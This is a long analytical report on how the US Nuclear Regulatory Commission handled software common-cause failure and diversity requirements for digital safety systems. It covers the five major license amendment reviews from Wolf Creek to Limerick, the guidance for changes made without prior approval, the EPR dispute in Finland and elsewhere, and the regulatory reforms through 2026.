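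The staff also rejected NEI's request to exclude equipment that is not safety-related. The title of revision 8 referred to digital "safety systems," but the title of revision 9 refers to digital I&C systems in general, in line with the Commission's wording. But revision 9 gives applicants more freedom in other ways. Revision 8 mentioned NRC-approved alternatives to diversity and testing, and revision 9 also explains how to review methods that are new to the agency.

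### A policy that assumes a control room

The requirement for backup displays and controls depends on a plant having operators and, as the Commission wrote it in 1993, a main control room. Dorman acknowledged that the staff's new draft rested on the same assumption, though the staff meant it to apply to any reactor technology. If an application came in for a plant that did not fit this assumption, the staff would consult the Commission.

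NEI had asked the staff to make this requirement depend on risk, like the others. The staff thought this was impractical because operators without independent controls could not perform critical functions by hand after a digital failure. They also said that the requirement only clarified existing regulations, and that an owner could request an exemption from those. The Commission partly agreed with NEI and allowed a different approach if the plant would be comparably safe.

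NEI then objected to a sentence in the draft guidance saying that backup controls outside the main control room could not satisfy the requirement. The staff disagreed but rewrote the section. Under the final text, an owner who proposes a different approach should generally still show that the manual actions are feasible and reliable, that operators have procedures and training, and that the equipment is of adequate quality and does not share the software's weakness. These conditions apply wherever the equipment is.

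The change allows for remotely operated plants, but it does not remove the need for operators. A design with nobody available to act would also have to justify departing from those conditions by showing that it was as safe as a plant where operators can take over. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards considers manual backup that does not depend on software an important principle of digital design. Such backup is useful because it covers failures that the designers of an automatic backup did not foresee.

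### The argument for diversity and the industry's objection

The case for the policy starts from the claim that some design errors will survive careful development and testing. NEI largely accepts this, but Campbell objects that only the policy for digital systems assumes the resulting failure will happen. For other equipment, plants have traditionally relied on quality assurance, testing and maintenance. The staff justify the difference by saying that most digital systems are too complex to test fully. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards adds that software can fail in new ways, such as when a processor locks up silently or does not finish all its safety tasks within its operating cycle.

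The policy also assumes that an applicant cannot be confident enough that such errors are absent. NEI disagrees more strongly with this assumption, arguing that the concerns of 1991 are out of date because standards for digital equipment have matured and other industries use software in safety systems. It also cites research on modern hazard analysis, in which engineers look systematically for unsafe interactions in a design. Researchers gave teams real system designs containing defects that had caused plant events or that developers had discovered late, and the teams found the defects without being told about them. This is good evidence that the method works on errors of that kind, but it does not show how many errors remain undiscovered.

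NEI's figures from plant operation have a similar limitation. One utility reported that digital feedwater and turbine controls had cut reactor trips related to those systems by 74 to 95 percent. These controls run continuously, so faults show up quickly, and the trip figures measure unnecessary shutdowns. The figures support replacing old control equipment but give little information about whether a protection system would act in a rare accident.

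If an undetected error disabled every channel, the plant would need some other way to prevent serious harm. NEI does not dispute this, but wants the assessment to count anything else in the plant that could help, including procedures. The 1993 policy already counted other systems and operator actions. The 2023 version also let an applicant show that the remaining risk is small.

Finally, the policy assumes that a diverse backup removes more risk than it adds, and NEI's objection is strongest here. Campbell cites research by the Electric Power Research Institute that found that errors in system requirements contributed most to the nuclear plant events it studied. A backup built to the same mistaken requirements would share the error, and tests against those requirements would not reveal it. He also cites aviation experts who say the complexity of diverse systems has contributed to errors leading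 to aircraft accidents. A second system costs money to design and maintain, which gives owners a reason to keep aging equipment that may be less safe.

The requirements problem is most serious when a backup copies the main system's function. Since 1993 the policy has allowed the backup to perform a different function, but both systems may still rely on the same faulty analysis of the accident. Neither Campbell nor the staff estimated how much risk a typical backup adds through its complexity, so their exchange does not settle whether a particular plant would be safer with a backup.

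NEI's Campbell also argued that the NRC could accept techniques other than diversity without changing its regulations, because Criterion 22 calls for design techniques "such as" diversity. The 2023 policy accepts other techniques, and the staff presented their proposal as needing no rule change.

The remaining dispute is mainly about how much an applicant has to prove. The draft of revision 9 required independent confirmation that a hazard analysis was "correct and complete." NEI replied that this was more than the NRC asks of ordinary accident analysis, which covers the most credible and limiting events without claiming to cover every possible one. The staff answered that an applicant who reduces diversity needs to justify confidence in the design, because nobody can ensure that it is free of common failures. The final version drops the independent confirmation and requires the applicant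 to show that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete."

NEI also objected to assuming that the software always fails, saying this could distort the results when combined with the pessimistic assumptions already common in fire risk models. In reply, the NRC staff kept the assumption as the normal method, with some discretion to accept lower values that were still conservative. They said they might consider realistic estimates once there was enough experience to support them. Plants can provide that experience only by installing digital safety systems, and the cost of a backup is one deterrent.

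## How US plants got digital safety systems approved

An owner who wants to put software into a safety system can either seek a license amendment or make the change under 10 CFR 50.59 without prior approval. Doubt about common-cause failure pushed owners toward amendments, and the best-known amendment reviews have taken between one and five years.

### Two routes to a change

An application for a license amendment describes the new equipment, gives the analysis behind it and proposes new pages for the license. NRC staff first decide whether the application is complete enough to review. They then send the owner written questions, which the owner answers in supplements, until the staff can write a safety evaluation. To issue the amendment, the agency must find reasonable assurance that the plant can run with the change without endangering the public. It made that finding for the largest of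 these projects, at the Limerick plant, in the approval letter *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026).

Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner's engineers compare the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes how the plant responds to accidents. The owner needs a license amendment if the change meets any of the rule's eight criteria, for example if it would more than minimally raise the likelihood of a malfunction or create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any that the report covers. A change to the technical specifications always needs an amendment. If no amendment is needed, the owner records the evaluation, installs the equipment and later sends the NRC a summary, which inspectors can follow up.

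A plant can use both routes at the same time. When Duke Energy modernized its Oconee plant in South Carolina, it could install digital versions of ordinary control systems without changing the license, according to the trade magazine POWER, but the protection system needed an amendment. The NRC's *Modernizing the Regulatory Infrastructure for Digital I&C* describes the same division across the industry. Owners make digital upgrades under 10 CFR 50.59 and have begun to make larger ones that require amendments. The amendments are better documented than the other upgrades, but they don't show all the digital equipment that plants have installed.

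### How doubt about software decided the route

Suppose a plant owner wants to replace the analog controllers on two emergency diesel generators with digital controllers that run the same program. The safety analysis already covers the loss of one generator, because the other can carry the load. But if a software error could stop both, the plant could lose all its emergency power. The analysis doesn't cover that result, so the owner would need a license amendment.

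The analog controllers could also have failed together, through a design flaw or a calibration mistake repeated on both. Engineers considered such failures very unlikely, so safety analyses generally left them out, and nobody asked for an amendment because of them. To treat software the same way, the owner had to argue that a shared software error was just as unlikely. That is hard when testing cannot cover every input and the operating record is short.

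An engineer who could not make the argument could apply for an amendment, redesign the controllers to differ from each other, or keep the analog equipment, which required no argument. An engineer replacing a whole protection system had fewer options, because applicants had to assume the common failure under NRC policy, and the new equipment usually needed new technical specifications anyway.

### Wolf Creek and Oconee

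Wolf Creek, a single-reactor plant in Kansas, asked to replace a fairly small system, the controls that close the main steam and feedwater valves. Closing these valves isolates the steam generators, for example after a steam pipe breaks. NRC records show that the application also covered new valves and actuators. The owner applied on March 14, 2007, and the NRC issued the amendment on March 31, 2009, according to its *Wolf Creek Generating Station* (2009).

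The new controls used gate arrays, whose circuits carry out the logic directly, so no program runs during operation. This removes some software failures, such as a processor locking up. Design errors are still possible because an engineer has to specify the logic, and identical chips would contain the same mistake. To address this, the supplier's platform offers redundant logic cores of different designs. On January 30, 2009, two months before approval, NRC staff told the owner that they had concerns about its analysis of the new controls.

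Oconee's project was much larger. Duke wanted to replace the 1970s analog electronics in both the reactor protection system and the system that starts emergency cooling with a German-built computer platform called Teleperm XS. The NRC had accepted the platform in May 2000. This kind of approval covers a supplier's general design, described in a topical report, and each plant then has to show only that its own use of the design fits. Duke Energy's *Defense in Depth and Diversity Assessment*, filed in 2003, dealt with the common-cause question years before the successful application.

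Duke Energy filed that application, *License Amendment Request for Reactor Protective System/Engineered Safeguards Protective System Digital Upgrade*, on January 31, 2008. By April 2009 the NRC's records included a fifteenth supplement to it. The agency approved the project in January 2010 and announced the approval on February 1.

According to the announcement (NRC, 2010), staff paid particular attention to whether the system gave safety commands diverse control pathways, which bears directly on common-cause failure. They also looked closely at two-way communication between subsystems, since a data link between channels can also carry a fault from one to another. They examined the tools Duke used to simulate and validate the system, inspected its procedures and watched equipment tests in Germany.

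*Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (Nuclear News, December 2011) reported that the first Oconee reactor to get the new digital system had used it for more than half a year. Duke planned to install it at Unit 3 in 2012 and Unit 2 in 2013. The article called the project the most extensive digital conversion yet at an operating American reactor, and noted that the analog equipment at all 104 operating American reactors was becoming hard to maintain or replace.

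Oconee's review took two years from the 2008 application, or more than five counting Duke's earlier licensing work. The NRC approved the platform's use at Oconee nearly ten years after accepting the platform itself. Only the two-year figure is plainly the length of a review, because the longer ones also include time Duke spent on design and on deciding what to submit.

### Diablo Canyon and Waterford

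Diablo Canyon in California replaced part of its analog protection equipment with computers in the 1990s, and in 2011 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, applied to replace those computers. The computers compared measurements with setpoints and passed the results to separate voting logic, which the project left unchanged. The new design divided their functions between two platforms, one using microprocessors and the other using the type of gate array that the NRC had reviewed for Wolf Creek. The gate arrays handled the functions that needed an automatic backup according to the common-cause analysis, and their differently designed cores provided the diversity within the system itself.

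The NRC approved the change in December 2016, about five years after the application. Six months earlier, the owner had announced that it would close both reactors by 2025, which left little time to recover the cost of new equipment.

By then the staff were revising the review process. They had previously waited for the owner to finish much of the detailed design and testing before deciding, so a company could spend heavily on a system before learning whether it could use it. In December 2018 the NRC issued guidance with an "alternate review process." According to the NRC's *10th WGDIC Meeting*, this process requires fewer documents and allows approval before factory acceptance testing, in which the supplier checks the completed system before shipping it. Only designs based on approved topical reports qualify. The staff also encouraged owners to meet with them before applying.

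Waterford, a Louisiana plant, was the first test of the process. In 2020 its owner, Entergy, applied to replace the core protection calculators, computers that use measured power, temperature, pressure and flow to estimate how close the fuel is to overheating and trip the reactor if the margin becomes too small. The NRC approved the change in August 2021. The calculators had been computers since Combustion Engineering designed them in the 1970s, so Waterford was replacing old software with new. The project did not change the trips that work without the calculators, such as the one for high pressurizer pressure. A shared error in the new software would therefore have disabled much less of the plant's protection than a shared error at Oconee would have.

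Early approval reduces the owner's financial risk, but reviewers have to approve the design before anyone has tested the finished software. After that, safety depends more on the owner's supervision of the supplier and on NRC inspections. A similar reliance on the developer had gone badly in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration certified the flight-control change involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. NRC staff compared that certification with their own process and reported no significant gaps in their rules for digital systems, though they identified practices to maintain or improve. The staff were assessing their own agency, so this is weaker evidence than an outside review would be.

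### Limerick's single protection system

Constellation proposed the most ambitious of the five projects for the two boiling-water reactors at its Limerick plant. Separate analog systems trip the reactor, start emergency cooling, isolate the steam supply and run a smaller cooling system when the reactor is cut off from its normal feedwater. Constellation wanted to combine their logic in one computer-based plant protection system built by Westinghouse.

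The new system works in three stages. Processors in the first stage compare sensor readings with limits, as bistables do in an analog plant. Processors in the second count the channels' votes, and those in the third send commands to pumps and valves. The stages resemble the older design, but a shared design error could now prevent both the reactor trip and emergency cooling.

Constellation responded with a Diverse Protection System outside the main platform. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024), an engineer's presentation, places it in Ovation, the digital system that handles ordinary plant control. Ovation also took over the equipment for accidents in which the control rods fail to enter the core. The NRC agreed that this equipment no longer had to be safety-related and removed a requirement that it automatically cut back feedwater. Ovation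 also runs new operator aids that automate some control room tasks.

The NRC's policy allows a backup that is not safety-related, but this backup shares the Ovation platform with several other functions. A fault in Ovation could disable the backup and the aids together, although the main protection system would still be available.

Much of the review concerned self-testing. Limerick's operators used to compare the readings of redundant channels by hand. The new software compares them continuously and sounds an alarm if any of four channels differs from the others by more than a set amount. Constellation asked the NRC to drop the manual checks that self-testing replaces.

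Staff worked through the signal path and let self-tests replace manual tests only where they could find the same faults. They kept manual tests for the modules that take in and send out trip signals, because no self-test covered those modules. They also kept them for the outputs that control flow in two of the cooling systems, and they kept all the sensor calibrations.

So the reviewers were willing to let software check software, one component at a time. These checks are good at finding a broken part, but the plant has to rely on the diverse system for an error that all four channels share.

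Constellation submitted its Limerick application on September 26, 2022, and the NRC accepted it for review on December 9. The NRC approved it on January 2, 2026, three years and three months after Constellation applied, although Limerick used the same alternate process as Waterford. The approval letter cites 30 supplements. One of them, in September 2023, replaced the entire application because Constellation had mistakenly put proprietary information in the public parts. The technical content was nearly the same.

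In 2025 Constellation was still answering questions about whether the hardware would withstand earthquakes, heat and electromagnetic interference. The NRC made the unfinished tests a condition of the license, so Constellation must complete and document them before it restarts a reactor with the new system. At least part of the last year of review therefore went into hardware questions and revised technical specifications, which a replacement without software might also have raised.

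### What Limerick was first to do

The NRC (2026) called Limerick the first operating plant it has authorized to make a major retrofit that "replaces multiple analog safety systems with a single digital plant protection system." Other descriptions are less precise. For example, when the Energy Department gave the project a $50 million cost-shared award in January 2022, *First digital safety system upgrade for the US nuclear power sector* (Himmelstein, 2022) reported that Limerick would be the first American plant to upgrade to a fully digital safety system.

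Oconee had a claim to that description twelve years earlier. In 2010 the NRC said its approval of Oconee's system was the first for an integrated digital system that both trips the reactor and starts emergency equipment. POWER's *Note on the Oconee Top Plant* quotes an NRC spokesman who described the installed equipment as the first complete system of that kind at an American plant. The magazine published the note because its own coverage had made Oconee sound like the first digital upgrade of any sort. Limerick stands out for the number of separate analog systems it merges into one.

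Constellation (2026) describes the $167 million Limerick project as the first large-scale demonstration of a digital safety upgrade at an operating American plant, with support from the Energy Department's program for keeping existing reactors running. According to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*, the company will install the system in phases and fit the digital control rooms during refueling outages. It had planned to start with Unit 1 but told the NRC in May 2023 that it would start with Unit 2.

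The approval left at least one licensing question open. In its *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time*, Constellation asks to restore a program that the NRC approved in 2020. The program uses risk estimates to decide how long the plant may run with equipment out of service.

### Comparing the five reviews

| Plant | What the owner replaced | Applied | Approved | Protection against a shared design error |
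|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Creek | Controls for steam and feedwater isolation valves | March 2007 | March 2009 | Gate arrays that run no program |
| Oconee | Reactor protection and safeguards actuation | January 2008 | January 2010 | Diverse control pathways |
| Diablo Canyon | Computers that compare measurements with setpoints | 2011 | 2016 | Two platforms, one with differently designed cores |
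| Waterford | Core protection calculators | 2020 | August 2021 | Other reactor trips that do not use the calculators |
| Limerick | Several analog safety systems, merged into one | September 2022 | January 2026 | Separate Diverse Protection System |

Reviews did not steadily get faster. Waterford's was the shortest and came after the NRC had streamlined its process, but that project also replaced one computer system with another. Limerick's review used the streamlined process and took longer than Oconee's, but its request covered more. With five projects of such different sizes, nobody can separate the effect of the process from that of the scope.

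The dates are also a poor measure of the burden the common-cause policy imposed. Every owner had to address the risk of a shared error and found a way to do so that the NRC accepted. But the reviews also covered communication between channels, equipment testing, technical specifications and, at Limerick, a filing mistake. Estimating how much time the diversity requirement added would require counting the hours that staff and applicants spent on each subject. Total review time also leaves out the projects that owners never proposed because they expected a long review.

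### Rewriting the guidance for changes without approval

Owners wanted a dependable way to use 10 CFR 50.59 for equipment less important than a whole protection system. A joint task force of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote the main guide, NEI 01-01, in 2001, updating an earlier EPRI guide to match changes in the rule. The NRC endorsed it in 2002 in a regulatory issue summary, RIS 2002-22. These summaries explain the agency's position without adding requirements.

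Even after the NRC endorsed NEI 01-01, its staff had concerns about the guidance, which they discussed with industry representatives on November 14, 2013. A plant owner could therefore follow the guidance and still not know whether inspectors would accept the result.

Repairing the guidance took more than three years and more than 50 public meetings, by the industry's count in NEI's *Industry readying for digital upgrades of safety-related instrumentation and control systems*. NEI set up a working group of industry experts and NRC staff in 2015. The staff published a first draft supplement to RIS 2002-22 for comment in the NRC's *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades* (2017). Another draft, published in March 2018 as the NRC's *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades* (2018),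 kept RIS 2002-22 and the endorsement of NEI 01-01 in effect. The final supplement came out on May 31, 2018.

The supplement let the owner of the two diesel generators make the missing argument in a qualitative assessment of the new controllers, much like the argument that NRC reviewers accept for a control room chiller. If the assessment shows that a shared failure is sufficiently unlikely, the owner doesn't need an amendment for that reason. "Sufficiently" means much less likely than the single failures that the safety analysis covers, and about as unlikely as the shared failures that it leaves out, such as maintenance errors. Digital equipment thus gets the same treatment that analog equipment always had, provided that the owner can support the comparison, which is still a matter of judgment.

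NEI later wrote a second guide, Appendix D to its general handbook on 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC noted while reviewing a December 2016 draft that NEI intended the appendix to replace NEI 01-01 on questions about that rule. The agency endorsed the May 2020 version, with additions of its own, in *RG 1.187, Rev. 2*. Owners then had two sets of guidance from different years on overlapping questions.

Neither guide made clear that owners could use the second route for the most important systems. The 2018 supplement did not address wholesale replacement of a reactor protection system or an engineered safety features actuation system, and owners took its wording to mean that such projects always needed an amendment. In November 2026 the NRC proposed to remove that wording from RIS 2002-22 and its supplement. In the Federal Register notice, the NRC wrote that the language "gave a mistaken impression"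 of a restriction, according to an AI-assisted news story, Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). In the draft, the NRC also states that the qualitative assessments are meant to address software common-cause failure, and it encourages owners to use the latest versions of the guidance.

The notice, FR Doc. 2026-23629 in docket NRC-2026-5248, appeared on November 20 with a 30-day comment period. The staff will consider the comments before deciding whether to issue the revision. As of December 4, the comment period was still open and the change was still a proposal.

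If the NRC adopts the draft, an owner will still have to satisfy the eight criteria. That will be hard for a reactor protection system, because in license reviews the staff have refused to accept good design alone as proof that a common failure is improbable. A system that contains two different designs, like Diablo Canyon's gate arrays, would have a better case.

Technical specifications are the other obstacle. Limerick's amendment removed more than 50 pages of them for Unit 1 and revised many more, which 10 CFR 50.59 does not let an owner do without NRC approval. An owner could install new equipment without an advance review by keeping the existing specifications, but technicians would then have to continue many manual tests that the equipment can do itself.

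## Whether the caution became a stalemate

A regulatory stalemate is a delay that persists because each side is waiting for the other to act. Owners hold back applications until they know what the regulator will accept, and the regulator won't clarify or relax its rules until owners supply more experience with the equipment.

A justified refusal and a stalemate can look the same from outside, because the old equipment stays in place either way. When a refusal is justified, the regulator can name the missing evidence, and an applicant who supplies it gets an approval. A stalemate can end without new evidence about the equipment, once the regulator explains what it wants or somebody pays for the first attempt. Delay can also occur without either, when the rule is clear but complying costs more than the upgrade is worth to the owner.

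### Testing the American record

"Stalemate" fits whole protection systems rather badly. The NRC approved all five of the best-known amendment requests, from Wolf Creek to Limerick, though that count excludes projects that owners withdrew or never proposed. Owners knew from 1993 that a diverse backup would satisfy the policy. Among the five projects, Oconee's was the first to replace a plant's main analog protection systems, and the NRC approved it in 2010. The next was Limerick, whose owner applied more than twelve years later. If uncertainty alone had held other owners back, some should have followed Oconee sooner, unless the years of licensing work behind its approval put them off.

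The case for a stalemate is stronger for smaller equipment, where the delay was probably avoidable because clarification could end it. The 2018 supplement ended years of doubt about changes without prior approval by settling on a form of argument, and it did not depend on any discovery about how often digital controllers fail together. The NRC's November 2026 proposal to delete wording that owners had misread also suggests that unclear guidance contributed to the delay.

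Earlier installations would have given the staff less of the operating experience they wanted than one might expect. If twenty plants had installed identical digital systems ten years sooner, and had needed them as often as Turkey Point needed its sequencers, the systems would have met about 270 real demands. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 demands would take about 3,000. Early adopters might have found defects, as Turkey Point did, but they could not have settled the argument about the probability of failure.

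### What the delay cost

*Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Thomas and Scarola, 2018), a report for Idaho National Laboratory, provides the most direct evidence that common-cause failure held owners back. It says some operators had deferred upgrades of critical systems because of this problem and instead maintained their analog equipment with costly engineering work. Suppliers of analog technology were disappearing, and spare parts and technical support were running short. Plants also had to cut operating costs to compete with cheap gas and subsidized renewables.

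It is unclear how many operators "some" refers to. The Energy Department paid for the report through a program for keeping existing reactors running, and Scarola worked for a private engineering firm, so neither author was disinterested. Still, Benner and Arndt, who viewed the agency favorably, also described companies as reluctant to apply. Calculating the cost of the deferrals would require each plant's maintenance records and its estimate for the upgrade it did not make, and owners have little reason to publish either.

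Plants would have lost some of the savings under any regulator that took common-cause failures seriously. Thomas and Scarola attribute the benefits of digital technology to integration, interconnection and standardization. One controller can do the work of several, so plants have fewer to buy and maintain. The same features also let one error affect many functions at once.

The NRC manual's risk estimates for Surry and Sequoyah give a rough upper limit on how much safety a plant gives up by keeping an analog protection system. Failure of that system contributes 6.3 percent of core damage risk at Surry and 1.3 percent at Sequoyah, so even a perfect replacement could remove no more than that. If aging parts doubled the old system's chance of failing, core damage risk would rise by the same percentages.

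A bad replacement could do much more harm. Core damage would be about 1,300 times as frequent at Surry if the protection system always failed, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure adds about 1.3 times the present risk. The figure accepted for Sizewell B was less than one failure in 1,000 demands. If an owner installed software that only just met that figure, with no backup, core damage would become about 2.2 times as frequent at Surry and 1.4 times as frequent at Sequoyah. With a backup that worked nine times in ten when the software failed, the increases would be about 7 percent and 3 percent.

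The software might be far better than its owner could prove, so these numbers are not a forecast. But they suggest that, for protection systems, the NRC was guarding against a larger loss of safety than the delay caused. This reasoning is much weaker for equipment such as a control room chiller, whose failure leaves operators with time and alternatives.

### Why owners waited

The technical rule explains part of the delay. Thomas and Scarola use "qualification" to mean both technical and regulatory acceptability because they consider the two closely linked, and their report recommends research as well as regulatory work. One proposal is to test certain digital devices exhaustively, including their internal states. Another is to ensure that no event can trigger a hidden defect in several redundant systems at once. Timing differences provided this protection by accident at Turkey Point, and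 the proposal would make it a deliberate design method. New engineering methods would not have helped much if the regulator's attitude had been the only obstacle.

Unpredictable review makes the same rule more expensive. Owners can budget for a backup they expect to need, but if they do not know what evidence reviewers will want, they must also budget for redesign and delay. The NRC's remedies support this explanation. Its staff spent years clarifying guidance and moving approval ahead of factory testing, which they would have had little reason to do if the diversity requirement had been the only problem.

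Applicants caused some of the delay themselves. Limerick's owner had to replace its whole application because of a filing mistake, and a long list of supplements can mean either that the reviewers were demanding or that the application was not ready. Wahlström, a Finnish control specialist, addresses the same problem in *Systems engineering for nuclear I&C*. He wants developers to collect evidence of how they worked as they go, because nobody can prove the absence of design errors. He also recommends writing the safety case alongside the design and getting the owner, the supplier and the regulator to agree on the requirements and documents early.

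Wahlström also warns that discussion can become endless unless the parties accept that complete proof is impossible. The NRC risked this when it drafted a demand for a "correct and complete" hazard analysis, which it later softened.

Weak economics may matter as much as any of this. Ignoring interest, a $167 million project like Limerick's costs about $8 million a year over 20 years, but about $33 million a year over five. Diablo Canyon's owner had already decided to close both reactors when it won approval for its new system. Limerick went ahead with a $50 million federal award. The subsidy is consistent with a stalemate, since the first owner bears costs that later ones avoid, but it is equally consistent with weak economics.

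Wahlström goes further and argues that digital control played only a minor part in the nuclear industry's wider troubles. He mainly blames the reaction to three major accidents, which led to more complex regulation, declining interest from large companies and fewer young engineers. He calls himself an old-timer in control engineering, so he may be defending his own field. Much of his argument also concerns new plants. But he acknowledges that licensing safety automation has caused delays and raised costs.

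These explanations compound one another. The diversity rule added to the cost of an upgrade, unpredictable review added more, and the plant's remaining life determined whether the upgrade was worth the total. An owner expecting to run a plant for thirty more years might accept a review that would not be worthwhile for a plant with eight years left.

### Digital protection in other countries

France used computers for reactor protection in its 1,300-megawatt plants from the 1980s, Britain did so at Sizewell B in the 1990s, and South Korea did so in plants that opened in the 2000s. All were new plants designed around the equipment. Most American owners had the harder job of fitting software into plants that the NRC had licensed with analog systems. The NRC also approved computer-based protection in a new reactor design, Westinghouse's AP1000.

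Ownership probably mattered too. France built a series of twenty 1,300-megawatt reactors for one national utility, which could spread the cost of a first approval across all of them. South Korea's reactors also have a single operator. American reactors belong to many companies and vary more in design.

Foreign regulators do not appear to have ignored common failures. An NRC comparison described in Nuclear Plant Journal found that they all recognize that plants need defense in depth and diversity, and that there are various accepted methods for showing that a plant has enough. British regulators are stricter than American ones in one respect, because they expect at least one of the diverse systems for the most important functions to work without a computer.

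### The EPR dispute

The EPR, a large pressurized-water reactor from the French company Areva, was the clearest test of foreign practice. Finland and France were already building EPRs when their regulators objected to the control systems. According to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*, the Finnish regulator, STUK, raised its first queries in December 2008. British regulators noted that the issue was serious in April 2009, and the French regulator, ASN, sent its questions in October 2009.

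In November 2009 the three regulators published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). They found that the design did not comply with the principle that safety systems must be independent of the control systems whose failures they guard against, because the two had a "very high degree of complex interconnectivity." Areva and the plants' owners agreed to change the architecture. The regulators allowed solutions to differ between countries as long as each achieved an equivalent level of safety. World Nuclear News expected Olkiluoto 3, the Finnish EPR, to have a separate analog backup.

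The refusal was justified in its early stages. The regulators named a specific defect, the company accepted that the design had to change, and the remedy was similar to what American policy would have called for. The later stages are harder to classify.

In 2010, STUK was satisfied with the proposed changes but wanted clearer documentation of the systems' independence (World Nuclear News, *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems*). It approved the overall architecture only in April 2014, and still asked for further studies before final approval (World Nuclear News, *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture*). Dalton (2014), in *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*, put the project about seven years behind schedule and gave verification of the control system's documentation as one of the reasons.

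The owner, TVO, and the builder, Areva, blamed each other. TVO complained that design of the control system had not gone as planned. Areva replied, according to Nuclear Engineering International, by calling for "significantly more active cooperation" from TVO to obtain final approval, and pointed out that the French and British authorities had already approved the system. Areva was in a commercial dispute, so its account should be treated with some caution. The regulators had also said that each country's version might differ, so French approval did not establish that the Finnish version was ready.

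Each company was waiting for the other, which resembled a stalemate, but one between customer and supplier. The contract made it worse because TVO had bought the plant for a fixed €3 billion, which gave each side a financial reason to show that the other had caused the delay. Wahlström advises against buying design projects at a fixed price.

The control systems did not account for all of Olkiluoto 3's delay. Construction began in 2005 for a planned start in 2009, so the plant was already late in the first year of the safety dispute. The consortium later said the start was postponed again, to 2018, because of disagreements with TVO over instrumentation and control, according to Power Technology's *EPR Construction Site Finland*. World Nuclear News' *Automation adjustments delay OL3 grid connection* attributes another delay, during commissioning, to changes in the plant's automation, especially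 the turbine controls. These are ordinary equipment, and the diversity rules had little to do with them.

### Stricter, laxer or more predictable

Olkiluoto 3 also weakens the idea that the NRC was unusually slow. According to NS Energy, the plant's safety system uses Teleperm XS, which the NRC approved for Oconee in two years. STUK took more than five years from its first queries to approve the architecture. The two reviews are too different in scope to rank the regulators, because STUK had to assess a whole new plant, including the links between safety and ordinary control, while Oconee's project covered only the protection and safeguards systems. But they do show that the United States was not the only country to have a long dispute over digital safety systems.

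The timing of the review mattered more at Olkiluoto than its strictness. World Nuclear News noted that the British and American systems require designers to finish such studies before construction starts, whereas Finland and France had to resolve the problem at plants already well into construction. Early agreement on the architecture protects an owner from the expense of resolving such problems that late, even if the review is no shorter.

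Regulators have since moved closer together. Garcia, in *Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*, describes a framework that a task group of national regulators was developing. Under this framework, diversity is the primary means where a plant has to prevent or mitigate common failures from design faults. Applicants should show that a common failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or is not risk significant. This is nearly the wording of the NRC's 2023 policy, and the resemblance is unsurprising because Garcia works for the NRC and leads the task group. The position does not bind member countries, which may still use different methods.

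Even when countries agree on principles, an applicant must still learn each country's procedures. Wahlström cites a 2020 Nuclear Energy Agency estimate that adapting a plant to a new national regulatory system adds about 30 percent to its cost. That figure covers the whole plant, so the share due to digital systems could be small. But it does suggest that the advantage of the French and Korean programs came from repeating a design under the same regulator. Regulatory reviews become predictable with practice, and an agency that reviews one large retrofit every few years gets little practice.

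### Reform since 2016

The NRC began revising its own process with an action plan in 2016, which Thomas and Scarola describe as aiming for clearer guidance and more predictable, timely decisions. It then issued the 2018 supplement on changes that plants can make without prior approval and introduced the alternate review process. These steps addressed unpredictability but not the diversity policy, which the Commission relaxed in 2023.

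Later, in Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, President Trump directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks." The agency's main response was a 553-page proposal of 17 measures, issued on July 1, 2026, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026), Chairman Ho Nieh promised to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism."

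None of the 17 measures in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* is devoted to digital safety systems, but several affect them. The most relevant one concerns 10 CFR 50.59 and would let an owner use risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. The change would also have to preserve defense in depth and safety margins.

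This would help less with software than it first appears. The rule's other criteria would remain, including the one about malfunctions with a different result, which is the obstacle for identical controllers on two diesel generators. The NRC would also require a risk model that fully covers the change and that the agency has already accepted in another application. Plant risk models did not cover software in that detail in 2022, so owners would probably have to assume a deliberately high failure probability.

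Other parts of the proposal would affect digital systems indirectly. Applicants could justify departures from the general design criteria, which include the diversity criterion, without requesting a formal exemption. A new optional quality standard would cover software in digital safety equipment, but only for applicants who want to build another copy of a reactor design already in operation. Owners of existing plants may gain most from the NRC's proposal to let renewed licenses run for up to 40 years instead of 20, which would give them longer to recover the cost of an upgrade.

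The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a separate rule proposed in December 2025, would write common-cause failure more firmly into the regulations by adopting a newer industry standard for safety systems. Unlike the 1991 edition now in force, the 2018 edition requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The NRC would make only the sentence stating this requirement binding and treat the rest of the clause as guidance, so applicants could use measures other than diversity. Work on this rule began before the executive order. The reform drive has so far not abandoned the principle behind the 1993 policy.

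### Fewer reviewers and less outside advice

In November 2026 the NRC published a rule limiting its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviews the agency considers legally required, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The executive order had called for cutting the committee to its statutory minimum. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by December 17. The rule drops language that lets the Commission refer license amendments to the committee, and all five of the large digital projects reached the NRC as license amendments. The committee would also lose its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and its right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule.

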